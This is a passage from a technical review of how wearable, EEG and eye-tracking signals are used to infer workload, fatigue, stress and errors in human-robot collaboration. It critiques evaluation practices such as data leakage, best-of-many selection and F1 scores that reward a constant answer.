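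Pereira and colleagues interpret the higher RMSSD in that experiment as lower stress. In a 12-person experiment with the same pattern, they suggest that people working without the robot may have been distracted. Both explanations are plausible, but choosing between them after seeing the data makes it possible to explain any result. A designer should write down beforehand whether a rise or a fall in RMSSD would count as higher load.

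Construction research is at a similar stage. In *Exploring psychophysiological methods for human-robot collaboration in construction*, Wong, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 studies and found that most were proofs of concept. They add that participants are often students who have never worked in construction. These students probably have to concentrate harder on a task like bricklaying than experienced workers do.

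### New days, new people and new tasks

Models of cognitive load perform best on the people and sessions they were trained on. For example, the classifiers in the multiple-choice experiment were less accurate on new people.

Models are less accurate on a new day, even for the same person, because the electrodes sit in slightly different places and the person may have slept badly or had more coffee. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested models that identify danger from passengers' brain activity, and all of them did worse on a session from another day than within a single session. On the new day, the best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and EEGNet, a small neural network that many EEG researchers use, had 0.67. For cognitive load, *DARE-EEG* (2026) describes a public dataset suited to the same test, in which 15 people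 did a multitasking exercise at three levels of difficulty in three sessions a week apart.

Cognitive load is even harder to infer for people who were not in the training data. *ProtoGIB-Workload* (2026) explains that the connections a model finds between brain regions reflect both the task and the person's stable traits. If one person in the training data contributed mostly high-load recordings, the model can learn to associate that person's traits with high load, which does not help it assess someone new.

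In *Synheart Capacity* (2026), a model of stress and effort based on wearable sensors had an average balanced accuracy of 0.71 on people left out of training, where guessing gives 0.5. The standard deviation was 0.135, so the model worked well for some people but was little better than guessing for others.

Large pretrained models haven't solved the problem of estimating cognitive load in new people. Shama and colleagues tested two EEG foundation models on people not seen in training. The best correlation either model achieved between estimated and actual load scores was 0.29, so the estimates accounted for less than a tenth of the variation. They conclude that these models outperform earlier methods, but one of their comparison methods, a recurrent network using the strength of each frequency band, reached 0.30. All of these figures come from only five test participants.

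Task performance can indicate workload as well as a sensor can. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) reports 43 percent accuracy on new people from facial movement and 51 percent from task performance. Combining task performance with another description of facial movement gave 53 percent, a gain much smaller than the variation between test runs.

Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025), in *REVELIO*, ran one of the larger tests, with 83 people across a memory task, a driving simulator and two video games. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random high-load period than to a random low-load one. Guessing gives 0.5. On new people doing familiar tasks, the results were:

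| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Heart, skin, muscle and breathing signals | 0.62 |
| Facial movements | 0.74 |
| Eye tracking | 0.83 |
| Best combination | 0.87 |

For seated work, then, an eye tracker may be more useful than a set of body sensors. But eye movements also depend on what is on the screen. If a game's harder levels have more objects, the model can detect high load from where people look without detecting any mental effort. This may be one reason Oppelt and colleagues found that the model's performance collapsed on some tasks they had left out of training. They say the model estimates the demand a task imposes, because their labels came from the task's difficulty level.

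The model needs 40 seconds of data for each estimate. That is fast enough to suggest a break, but too slow to respond to a single confusing step.

### When physical, cognitive and autonomic load diverge

"Workload" can mean muscle fatigue, mental load or arousal of the nervous system. Chen and colleagues measured all three while twelve people guided a robot arm to trace a path on a sloping, corrugated board. The robot kept the marker pressed against the surface as they steered. Each person took part on three days, each at a different room temperature, and worked under six combinations of light and noise.

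Cognitive load was LHIPA with its sign reversed, and autonomic load was the skin conductance level. Both were relative to the person's own average. Physical load came from electrodes over two arm muscles:

physical load = ∫ (forearm activation² + upper-arm activation²) dt

Activation runs from 0 to 1. Squaring it gives extra weight to strong contractions, and the integral adds up the effort over the trial.

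| Room temperature | Physical load (median) | Cognitive load (mean, in standard deviations) | Autonomic load (mean, in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 °C | 27.8 | −0.30 | −0.77 |
| 24 °C | 36.2 | −0.01 | 0.51 |
| 30 °C | 37.8 | −0.19 | 0.45 |

Only the change in autonomic load was statistically significant, and all of it came between 18 and 24 °C. People traced equally well at every temperature, with an average error of about 8.5 millimetres.

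Chen and colleagues conclude that people kept up their performance by working harder to suppress discomfort, but a simpler explanation is that people sweat more in a warmer room.

The experiment shows that one kind of load can change without clear changes in the others. The task was always the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether LHIPA would have detected a harder one. Physical effort may also have changed, since its median was 36 percent higher at 30 °C than at 18 °C, but twelve people were too few to rule out chance.

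### Fatigue and drowsy drivers

Fatigue can mean sleepiness, mental exhaustion after long concentration, or tired muscles. Tired muscles are the easiest to recognise, because their electrical activity shifts towards lower frequencies as the fibres conduct signals more slowly.

Mental fatigue is easy to confuse with cognitive load. Wong and colleagues list stronger theta waves and more frequent blinking as signs of fatigue, but both can also occur when a task gets harder. In one experiment reviewed by Pereira and colleagues, people blinked more when they did arithmetic aloud during assembly, though talking itself can increase blinking. A robot therefore can't tell from blinks alone whether to simplify the task or suggest a break.

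Blink duration is a better guide to sleepiness, because drowsy people's eyelids close more slowly and stay closed longer. But it isn't specific to sleepiness either. In the flight simulator, average blink duration rose from 0.19 to 0.23 over the five days, and Shama and colleagues suggest this was because people were becoming more relaxed.

European law now requires drowsiness warnings in new vehicles. These systems rarely use heartbeat or brain activity, and some analyse steering instead. A drowsy driver tends to make fewer small corrections and then a sudden large one, and the software compares this with how the person drove earlier in the trip. Crosswinds and rough roads also change steering, and there is little driver steering to analyse when the car is keeping itself in its lane.

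Other systems point an infrared camera at the driver's face. A common measure is PERCLOS:

PERCLOS = time with the eyelids at least 80 percent closed / total time

If a driver's eyes are closed for 9 seconds in a minute, PERCLOS is 15 percent. A one-minute average detects a gradual decline in alertness well but is slow to catch a sudden one. A single three-second closure adds only 5 percentage points, yet a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 83 metres in that time. The system therefore needs a separate alarm for any long closure. Sunglasses can hide the eyes, and a driver squinting into low sun may look sleepy.

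Both methods detect the effects of drowsiness on behaviour, so they may miss a driver who feels very tired but is still steering well with open eyes. To test for this, researchers can ask drivers at intervals to rate their sleepiness, though the question may wake them up a little.

### Signals that precede a movement

A muscle's electrical activity starts some tens of milliseconds before the limb moves, because the fibres need time to build up force. Software detects this activity by taking the absolute value of the electromyography (EMG) signal, smoothing it, and checking when the result rises well above its resting level. Smoothing delays detection, so it has to be brief if a robot must predict a reach. Chen and colleagues averaged over 200 milliseconds, which is fine for measuring effort but would delay detection until the reach had already begun.

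Even with perfect detection, a 50-millisecond warning is short. A hand moving at one metre a second covers 5 centimetres in that time. An exoskeleton can use the warning to start its motors as the wearer starts to lift, but a robot arm can hardly plan a new path in 50 milliseconds. Muscles also tense when a person braces or grips without moving, which causes false alarms.

Brain activity can give an earlier warning. The EEG starts to shift a second or more before a voluntary movement, but the shift is hard to see without averaging many trials. Recognising the type of movement is also difficult. In *Decoding Motor Behavior Using Deep Learning and Reservoir Computing* (2025), EEG models trained on four people classified a fifth person's movements correctly only about 50 percent of the time.

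A system can compensate for a weak decoder by letting people correct it. In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026), the decoder identified people's intentions from imagined movements with 70 percent accuracy on recorded data and 86 percent in live use. The live system combined several successive predictions, and people could cancel a wrong one by looking away. The 86 percent therefore measures the whole system, including the user's ability to spot mistakes.

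### The brain's response to a robot's mistake

When someone notices a mistake, their own or a robot's, the voltage over the middle of the scalp dips and then rises, a response called an error-related potential. *Real-Time Mobile Robot Obstacles Detection and Avoidance Through EEG Signals* gives a delay of 250 to 500 milliseconds, with longer delays for more complex tasks. The person doesn't have to do anything, so a robot could in principle detect its mistake before anyone presses a button.

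Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues built a robot that worked this way (*Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, 2017). A light showed the person which of two objects was correct, and the robot began to move towards one. A switch under its arm recorded the moment the movement started. The software collected 800 milliseconds of EEG from that moment, then took another 10 to 30 milliseconds to decide whether the signal contained an error response. If the software found one, the robot switched to the other object.

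When the software got this wrong, people often produced a second, stronger response, apparently because the robot had disobeyed them. The table gives the accuracy from the researchers' later analysis of the recordings. They estimated chance accuracy by shuffling the labels.

| Response | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| To the robot's first choice | 64% | 56% |
| To any misreading of the first response | 74% | 58% |
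| To the robot abandoning a correct choice | 87% | 58% |

Salazar-Gomez and colleagues programmed the robot to choose correctly 70 percent of the time, but by following the first EEG response it could achieve only 64 percent. This is partly because they set the threshold to favour catching errors, since a missed error could injure someone. The second response is more promising, but they had not yet used it to control the robot, and these results come from only four people.

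The delay also limits the signal's uses. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels about 20 centimetres in 0.82 seconds, which may be acceptable for sorting objects but not for avoiding a collision.

Later results are better but hard to compare. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 articles, all on laboratory work, that reported average accuracies between 54 and 87 percent. In most of them the robot made a mistake in 20 to 35 percent of trials, so unless the researchers balanced the numbers of error and error-free trials, software that never reported an error would be right 65 to 80 percent of the time.

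The 54 percent figure comes from an experiment in which a person supervised a robot choosing where to drill. The robot still reached the correct target 97 percent of the time, because the supervisor could also correct it with hand gestures, which the software detected from arm muscle activity.

Some of the highest recent figures may have another explanation. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency*, had twelve people watch a figure move through a maze and press a button whenever it took a wrong turn. The software, trained separately for each person, recognised errors with 82 percent accuracy when people had only visual information. Accuracy was 91 percent when a tone and a vibration also signalled the error, and 86 percent when both were misleading. However, people pressed the button only on error trials, and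 the researchers analysed the EEG recorded around each press. They acknowledge that the software may have partly detected the press. A working system would have to recognise errors without a press to mark when they occurred.

In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) report that accuracy in detecting errors from new people's EEG was mostly between 70 and 90 percent, though barely above chance for some. They then trained a simulated robot arm with a reward of 1 minus the estimated probability of an error. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39 percent of attempts, compared with 54 percent when it learned from detailed hand-written rewards and none when it was only rewarded for finishing and penalised for collisions. The EEG came from an existing dataset of people watching a different robot, so the experiment shows that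 a robot can learn from a noisy error signal, but not that this arm learned what anyone wanted it to do.

Errors are also harder to detect when the software doesn't know when to look. *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* (2023), which concerns a powered arm or leg support, warns that continuous monitoring often produces many false positives. Suppose a detector makes one decision a second and correctly stays silent 95 percent of the time when nothing is wrong. If its mistakes are independent, the chance of ten seconds without a false alarm is

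0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

and in an error-free hour it would raise about 180 false alarms.

The error response may also be weakest when it is most needed. Achanccaray and colleagues describe an experiment in which people steered a robot arm while doing mental arithmetic, and their response to unexpected stops shrank as the arithmetic got harder. In another experiment, the response shrank when people became bored. A robot can't treat a missing error response as approval, because the person may be too busy or bored to notice what it did.

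### Engagement, and why timed events are easier to check

A shrinking error response might be a sign that someone has stopped paying attention, but the response appears only when the robot makes a mistake. For continuous monitoring, some researchers still use the EEG engagement index from the 1995 NASA experiments. Pereira and colleagues say it reflects effort, vigilance, attention, alertness and engagement. Because the index could mean any of these, it can't show whether someone is interested or merely struggling. Tests of the pretrained model UME, which included engagement, suggest that skin conductance isn't a strong alternative.

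A designer can often replace engagement with something observable, such as whether the person is looking at the task or how long they take to answer a question. A camera or a clock can measure these within seconds, although a person can look at a screen while thinking about something else.

Inferences from movement and error signals are easier to check than inferences about engagement and mood because other instruments can record the movement or error. A motion sensor records whether and when an arm moved, and a robot's log records whether the robot picked up the wrong part. Researchers can then count correct detections, misses and false alarms, and measure the delay to the millisecond. No such instrument records when frustration began, so researchers have to check a model of frustration against people's own reports or observers' opinions.

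*Online asynchronous detection of error-related potentials* (2020) used a strict test. A trial with an error counted as correct only if the detector responded within 1.5 seconds after the error and at no time before it. A trial without an error counted only if the detector never responded. A detector that fired constantly would therefore score zero, even though it caught every error.

The timing isn't always so clear. In *Continuous ErrP detections during multimodal human-robot interaction* (2022), a robot named a tool, moved its arm towards the workbench and then pointed. People might suspect from the arm's direction that it was heading for the wrong tool, but they couldn't be sure until the robot pointed. The log contains both moments but can't show which one the person reacted to.

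The robot's log also doesn't record what the person thought of each action. People may miss a real mistake or be surprised by a correct action. A good test therefore includes some unusual but correct actions. If the detector responds to those as well, it has learned to recognise surprise, and a robot that relied on it would undo some of its correct actions.

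## Testing a model on new people and new datasets

An error detector that responds to surprise rather than to error can still score well if the test contains no unexpected but correct actions. Any test score depends on what changed between the training data and the test data. Developers can test on other seconds of the same recordings, which changes almost nothing, or on another laboratory's data, which changes almost everything.

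### From a random split to a new dataset

| Test | What is new to the model | What a good score can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual windows | The model recognises the person or the moment |
| New session | The same person on another day | It works only for people who have given it labelled data |
| New person | Everyone in the test group | It detects a feature of the task, such as talking |
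| New stressor | Another cause of the same state | It depends on one type of sensor |
| New device | Another sensor | It depends on one laboratory's tasks and labels |
| New dataset | Usually people, task, sensor and labels together | The other laboratory may have used similar tasks |

The order is rough, and the right test depends on the product. For a watch that its owner calibrates for a week, the new-session test matters most, because the watch has to work for the same person a month later. A robot that meets strangers needs the new-person test. For the new-stressor test, a developer might train a model on mental arithmetic and test it on arguments. If the model fails, it has probably learned to detect arithmetic rather than stress.

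Testing on a new dataset comes closest to what happens when a customer installs the system. But so much changes at once that you can't tell which change caused a low score. The tests in the middle of the table can help identify the cause.

### How near-copies get into the test set

Suppose that software cuts a recording into 30-second windows and starts a new one every 10 seconds. The first covers seconds 0 to 30 and the second covers seconds 10 to 40, so they share 20 seconds, or two thirds of their data. If the developer then puts a random 80 percent of the windows into the training set, the chance that both neighbours of a test window stay out of it is

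0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

About 96 percent of test windows therefore share two thirds of their signal with a neighbouring window in the training set, which nearly always has the same label. A model can score well by finding that neighbour and repeating its label.

Removing the overlap between windows isn't enough, because two windows a minute apart still come from the same electrodes on the same wrist. If the stress task lasted ten minutes, they also have the same label. To avoid this problem, the developer puts all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set. To test the model on new sessions, the developer does the same with all of each day's data.

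Leakage can also happen before training starts. A developer may choose the features that work best on all the data, including the test people, or adjust the model's settings until the test score improves. Balancing the classes is another risk. SMOTE, a common method, creates synthetic examples of the rarer class by blending real ones. If the software does this before it sets the test people aside, the training set will contain blends of the test data.

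Chen (2026), in *Machine Learning Frameworks for Wearable-Based Stress Modeling in Naturalistic Settings*, reviewed 34 studies of stress in daily life and judged that 19 had at least one possible source of leakage. The risk of having the same person in both the training and test sets applied to 28 of the studies, and 13 of those did not explicitly address it. Chen worked from the published descriptions, so some of these researchers may have split their data properly without saying so.

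A high score isn't a reliable sign of leakage. Two of the studies reported 100 percent accuracy, and Chen suspected leakage in only one of them. Three other studies estimated a day's stress using data from that day, the day before and the day after. This is reasonable for studying old records, but a live system wouldn't have the next day's data.

### The FEEL benchmark

In FEEL, the largest comparison of models on unseen people, Singh and colleagues tested 16 models on 19 public datasets of electrodermal activity (EDA) and optical pulse recordings (PPG). Most of the datasets have fewer than 50 participants. Participants' activities included watching film clips, working hospital shifts and attending a semester of lectures. In 14 of the datasets, they wore the Empatica E4 wristband.

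The datasets had different labels, so the researchers converted them all into high or low arousal and positive or negative valence. Some of the conversions are debatable. In a dataset of everyday movements, they labelled running and jumping as high arousal with negative valence. In a dataset of people with alcohol use disorder, they labelled anxiety as high arousal, but stress and feeling overwhelmed as low arousal "to balance the dataset". A model may therefore fail on a new dataset because arousal was defined differently there.

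The researchers tested nine of the models on one person at a time, after training them on everyone else. The other seven models were versions of CLSP, the network pretrained to match signals with descriptions of feelings. One had no further training. The researchers trained the other six on examples from half of the people, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves.

Across 114 combinations of dataset, target (arousal or valence) and signals (EDA, PPG or both), the best F1 score for each ranged from 0.30 to 0.99 and averaged about 0.66. EDA alone gave the best arousal result in 12 of the 19 datasets and the best valence result in 13, so adding PPG often didn't help.

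By the researchers' count, models that used hand-made features won 107 of the 114 comparisons. CLSP, which also starts from such features, won 71. Networks trained on raw signals won only three, and two of those wins are doubtful. One is an F1 score of 0.83 on WESAD, the small laboratory stress dataset, with an accuracy of 56 percent. That combination is impossible. If a is the accuracy, the correct detections can't exceed a and the errors make up 1 − a, so

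F1 ≤ 2a / (1 + a)

F1 can't be higher than 0.72 when accuracy is 0.56. In Singh and colleagues' supplementary results, the WESAD row is nearly identical to the row for another dataset, so it is probably a copying error. In the second doubtful case, two different networks have exactly the same scores, which suggests that neither learned much from the signal.

For datasets of this size, the case for hand-made features is therefore at least as strong as the researchers claim. This doesn't show that any of the models recognise emotion well.

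### The best of sixteen

Each of the 114 scores is the highest that any model achieved on the test data. Choosing the best model this way inflates its score, because some of its advantage is luck. Suppose that 16 models guess at random whether arousal is high or low in 100 cases, half of them high. Each model will get about 50 right, give or take 5, but the best of the 16 will get about 59 right on average if their errors are independent. Real models tend to make the same errors as each other, so the inflation is usually smaller. A fair procedure would choose the model using one group of people and then test only that model on another group.

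Chance affects scores most in small datasets. The alcohol use disorder dataset has only 17 labelled segments, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by about 6 percentage points. Its best arousal score, 0.83, is among the higher ones in the benchmark.

Synthetic examples can also change the result. In a dataset of simulated job interviews, the F1 score of a random forest using PPG to classify arousal rose from 0.28 to 0.99 after the researchers applied SMOTE, which creates synthetic examples. Leakage could produce a jump like this. Before relying on the 0.99, readers should check that the published code sets aside each test person's data before creating the synthetic examples.

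### When a constant answer scores 0.79

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 65 percent of cases are high arousal and a program answers "high" every time. It catches every case, so its recall is 1, and 65 percent of its answers are right, so its precision is 0.65. Its F1 score is

2 × 0.65 / 1.65 = 0.79

The program has not used any signal. This holds only if F1 is calculated for the "high" class alone, as the supplementary results imply it was. On the dataset of university lectures, several models had an F1 score of zero and an accuracy of 26.13 percent, exactly the share of low-arousal segments, so they must have labelled every segment "low". The F1 score for valence also covers only one of the two classes.

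The published class counts are enough to calculate the F1 score of a constant answer on each dataset. For arousal, always answering "high" beats the best of the 16 models on nine of the 19 datasets. On six others, the best model is ahead by less than 0.05. The comparison is approximate because the researchers averaged F1 over people, which tends to lower the score of a constant answer slightly.

The best model is clearly ahead on the remaining four datasets, but most of those leads have another possible explanation. In WESAD, the stressed people were talking. In the dataset of everyday movements, "high arousal" included running and jumping. The third lead is on the job-interview dataset, where a version of CLSP also did well, with 95 percent accuracy compared with 86 percent for always giving the same answer. The fourth lead comes from the two networks with identical scores.

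### Transfer between settings, devices and labels

Singh and colleagues also grouped the datasets by setting, device and source of labels, then trained models on one group and tested them on another. The table compares some of their best results with the score from always giving the same answer, again calculated from the published class counts.

| Trained on | Tested on | Target | Best F1 (accuracy) | Constant answer, F1 (accuracy) |
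|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real life | Laboratory | Valence | 0.79 (67%) | 0.69 (53%) |
| Real life | Semi-realistic tasks | Valence | 0.78 (64%) | 0.79 (66%) |
| Semi-realistic tasks | Real life | Valence | 0.88 (80%) | 0.83 (70%) |
| Laboratory devices | Custom wristband | Valence | 0.81 (70%) | 0.95 (90%) |
| Expert labels | Self-reports | Valence | 0.76 (62%) | 0.76 (61%) |
| Labels from the stimulus or task | Self-reports | Arousal | 0.63 (52%) | 0.72 (56%) |

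In their abstract, Singh and colleagues describe four of these six results as good or effective transfer, but only one, from real life to the laboratory, clearly beats always giving the same answer. The last row matters most for anyone who hopes to detect how people feel with a model trained on laboratory tasks. Models trained on labels from the stimulus or task reached at most 0.63 on self-reported arousal and 0.59 on self-reported valence.

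The device comparison has two further problems. All the data from the custom wristband comes from a single study, which also differed from the others in its people, tasks and labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the device. The abstract reports an F1 score of 0.73 on the Empatica E4 for models trained on laboratory devices, but in the supplementary results that score belongs to models trained on the custom wristband. Those trained on laboratory devices scored 0.58 for valence and 0.68 for arousal. Two rows of the summary table seem to have been swapped.

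### Why real-life models seem to do better in the laboratory

Models trained on real-life data scored up to 0.79 on laboratory data but at most 0.49 on other real-life data. Singh and colleagues suggest that varied training data makes a model robust, but that real life is too varied for any model to do well on it. Their explanation is plausible, but the two scores are not comparable.

The 0.79 is for valence and the 0.49 is for arousal. The real-life models scored at most 0.42 for valence in their own setting, so comparing valence with valence makes the result even more puzzling.

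The tests also differed. Within the real-life setting, the researchers trained on three datasets and tested on the fourth, repeated this with each dataset as the test set, and averaged the results. The class counted in the valence score makes up 90 percent of one dataset and 15 percent of another. A model that learns which class is common in three datasets can therefore be badly wrong about the fourth, which may be why accuracy for valence was at most 46 percent. The researchers tried only two kinds of model in this test but nine in the transfer to the laboratory, so the best-of-many effect was larger in the transfer.

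The researchers also seem to have calculated F1 in two ways. When models are trained and tested in the same setting, the F1 scores stay close to the accuracy, as they do when F1 is averaged over both classes. When models are tested in a different setting, the F1 scores are often much higher than the accuracy, as they are when F1 is calculated only for the more common class. The same pattern appears when the researchers divide people by gender. For valence in women, models trained on men had an F1 of 0.71 and an accuracy of 58.9 percent, while models trained on other women had an F1 of 0.55 and an accuracy of 55.5 percent. Most of the apparent advantage of training on men therefore disappears when the models are compared by accuracy.

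For the real-life models, a gap remains between 67 percent accuracy in the laboratory and 46 percent in their own setting. Class balance may still explain part of the laboratory figure. Singh and colleagues list twelve valence results for retrained CLSP models that used EDA, with or without PPG, in this transfer. Eleven have an accuracy between 64 and 66 percent and an F1 score between 0.76 and 0.79. A model that always predicted the scored class would get about the same results if 65 percent of the cases were in that class. The published counts put the share at 53 percent. The models learned something useful about valence if those counts describe the data they were tested on, but they may have learned nothing if the true share was nearer 65 percent. The class counts for that test would show which is the case.

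### Retraining makes the test easier

"Cross-dataset" can mean two different tests. In one, developers train a model on one dataset and test it on another without further training. In the other, they also retrain it on part of the new dataset before testing it on the rest.

The 2026 stress study by Can and colleagues mostly used the second kind of test. Its score of 76 on data from students' daily lives is better evidence of how well such models generalize than its higher scores on WESAD, where the classifier had trained on other people from the same dataset. Almadhor and colleagues reported 98 percent for their 2025 cross-domain framework, but they used a random split, which is the easiest kind of test.

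In the supplementary results of Singh and colleagues, CLSP classified arousal in WESAD from EDA and PPG with 54 percent accuracy without retraining, while a network trained on WESAD reached 92 percent. (CLSP scored 75 percent in the earlier EEVR experiment.) A customer who can't collect labelled data should expect accuracy closer to the score without retraining. A customer who can collect it should ask how many labelled examples the supplier used and whether they came from the same people as the test data.

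### What a buyer should ask for

A single F1 score isn't enough. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight:

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

A program that always answers "high" has a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 however common high arousal is. It also scores no better than guessing on the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 for guessing. Of the 22 studies in Chen's review that sorted people into classes, only three reported any of these measures, and only seven reported a baseline model.

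A buyer should ask the supplier for:

- **The raw counts.** The numbers of correct detections, misses, false alarms and correct non-detections are enough to calculate every measure above except AUROC. They also show which class an F1 score refers to.
- **Results for each person.** An average of 80 percent could mean that the model fails completely for one user in five. The margin of error should come from the number of people, because a thousand windows from 15 people are still evidence about only 15 people.
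- **A test on data the developers had not used.** The supplier should say how many models they tried and confirm that they chose one before the final test. If the product will use a different sensor or serve a different kind of worker, the test should too.
- **The score of a constant answer.** For a model calibrated to each user, the better comparison is a program that always gives that person's usual state.
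- **The score without body signals.** A model that uses only movement, the time of day or the current task may do just as well. If it does, the buyer doesn't need the heart or skin sensor.
- **The share of data the software rejected.** A model that is 90 percent accurate on the cleanest half of a shift has not been tested on the other half.

If the supplier gives only an accuracy, a, and an F1 score, the buyer can still compare them. An F1 score close to 2a / (1 + a) means that nearly all the correct answers were in one class, so the model may do little more than give the same answer every time. A higher F1 score means that there is a mistake in the reported results.

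## How the inferences hold up in daily life

In most laboratory tests, people sit still for an hour or two while researchers control what happens to them. In daily life they climb stairs, drink coffee, argue and take their watches off to charge them. Many watches nevertheless report a stress score all day. Martinez, Grover and colleagues (2022), in *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress*, point out that this kind of monitoring relies on a laboratory finding that heart rate variability (HRV) falls when researchers put people under stress. It isn't clear that the same link holds for stress that arises in daily life.

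### Three months of stress scores

*Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared a watch's scores with its wearers' own reports. Students in the Netherlands wore a Garmin Vivosmart 4 for 85 days and received up to 352 questionnaires. Four times a day they rated "I feel stressed right now" and "I feel tired right now" from 1 to 7, and each morning they rated how well they had slept.

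Every three minutes, the watch calculates a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, HRV and movement. It also calculates a "body battery" score, which is Garmin's estimate of the wearer's remaining energy, and it estimates how long they slept. Siepe and colleagues averaged the stress and body battery scores over the half hour around each questionnaire, and fitted this model:

scoreᵢₜ = β₀ + β₁(reportᵢₜ − averageᵢ) + β₂averageᵢ + time of dayₜ + u₀ᵢ + u₁ᵢ(reportᵢₜ − averageᵢ) + errorᵢₜ

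Here i is the student and t is the moment. Because each student's average report is subtracted, β₁ measures how the watch's score changes when a student feels more stressed than usual for them. The term u₁ᵢ is the difference between student i's slope and the average slope. The sleep model had no time-of-day term.

| | Stress | Tiredness | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 730 | 781 | 709 |
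| Watch measure | Stress score | Body battery | Hours asleep |
| Average change per point of self-report (β₁) | +0.49 | −1.55 | +0.33 |
| The same, in standard deviations | 0.026 | −0.082 | 0.26 |
| Standard deviation of slopes between students | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.21 |
| Students whose slope runs the wrong way | 35% | 17% | 6% |

The last row is calculated from the two slope rows above it and relies on the model's assumption that slopes are normally distributed.

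A student who went from the lowest stress rating to the highest would see the watch's score rise by about 3 points out of 100 on average. The score varied far more with time of day, and was 19 to 23 points higher later in the day than in the morning at the same level of reported stress. For roughly a third of students, the score tended to fall when they felt more stressed.

Body battery matched reported tiredness somewhat better, falling by about 9 points across the full range of ratings. Each extra point of reported sleep quality went with about 20 more minutes of sleep recorded by the watch, and the association was positive for nearly everyone. However, reported quality accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in recorded duration, partly because people can sleep for a long time and still sleep badly.

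Siepe and colleagues repeated the stress analysis with windows from 15 minutes to four hours, placed before, around or after each questionnaire. The average slope stayed between 0.17 and 0.67. Age, gender and depressive symptoms made no meaningful difference. The link was weaker in the two groups that took part in summer, and zero in one of them. The researchers could not explain this.

### Mental stress and household chores

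Results from a watch on a student's wrist don't show whether better equipment would help. Uendes, Antonides and colleagues (2026), in *Electrocardiogram-Based Mental Stress Detection Amid Everyday Activities Using Machine Learning*, used clean ECG recordings from 127 people. The recordings were made in a laboratory, but between the stress tasks people stood, walked, washed dishes and vacuumed. The researchers calculated 55 features from each 30-second window and trained several models. XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, did slightly better than logistic regression. They tested the models on 26 people whose data they had not used in training.

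XGBoost reached an AUROC of 0.741, meaning it scored a randomly chosen stress window higher than a randomly chosen non-stress window about 74 percent of the time.

At the alarm threshold the researchers chose, the model caught 80 percent of the windows with stress, but it also flagged almost half of those without stress (specificity 0.512). Specificity was 0.787 during light activity, which here means standing. During moderate activity, which means walking and chores, it was 0.418, so the model flagged 58 percent of the windows without stress.

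Movement explains only part of the problem. If the test group had the same mix of activities as the full dataset, these figures imply a specificity of about 0.46 for people who were sitting and not doing a stress task, which is nearly as low as for chores. Many of those windows came just after a stress task, when the heart may not have settled, but leaving out the recovery periods raised the AUROC only to 0.751. The good result for standing may be misleading. People did every stress task sitting down, so the model could have learned to treat signs of standing as signs of no stress. It might then miss stress in a nurse or a packer who is standing.

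Uendes and colleagues also tested the model on new stressors, by leaving each stress task out of training in turn.

| Stress task | AUROC, task included in training | AUROC, task left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reacting quickly to avoid a tone | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Adding numbers heard at a fixed pace | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Solving pattern puzzles | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Waiting to sing in front of others | 0.57 | 0.56 |

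The singing task is the only social one, and the model hardly did better than guessing on it. The model did almost as badly when its training data included the task, so the limited transfer that the researchers describe doesn't fully explain the result. People's hearts clearly sped up while they waited to sing, and a model trained on that task alone reached 0.76. The wait lasted one minute and the other tasks four, so singing supplied few training windows, and the model trained on all the tasks mostly learned the patterns of the others. A designer who wants to detect embarrassment or fear of being judged needs to collect many examples of those states.

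### Where the results are better

The same Garmin model did a little better in a laboratory. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) had 60 people rest and do stressful mental tasks while wearing the watch and a chest strap. The watch's stress score differed between stress and rest. But heart rate had the strongest association of any bodily measure with how stressed people said they were, and the watch's score added little predictive value.

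Outside the laboratory, models trained on one person's data have given the more encouraging results. That makes sense if one student's score rises with stress and another's falls, because a shared model has to average the two.

*Detecting Prolonged Stress in Real Life Using Wearable Biosensors* (Tutunji, Kogias and colleagues, 2023) followed 83 first-year medical and biomedical students through an examination week and an ordinary week. The students wore a research wristband and answered questions six times a day. A random forest then classified each of those moments by week. The table gives its error rate, which would be about half with guessing.

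| Information used | Model of the same student | Model of other students |
|---|---|---|
| Body signals | 36% | 48% |
| Mood ratings | 33% | 46% |
| Both | 30% | 42% |

Models using only body signals did no better than chance on a new student. The personal models did better than chance, but every moment in a week had the same label, so their accuracy may partly reflect leakage, with the signals identifying the week itself, for example through the weather's effect on skin temperature.

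Berkemeier, Kamphuis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring affective state*, collected about 299 days of data from each of 16 doctoral candidates. Participants wore a smart ring, let an app record their phone use and location, and rated the valence and arousal of each day from 0 to 100. The researchers measured how closely the rank order of predicted ratings matched that of actual ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Models trained on a participant's own data averaged 0.30 for valence and 0.36 for arousal, while models trained on the other participants averaged 0.17 and 0.28.

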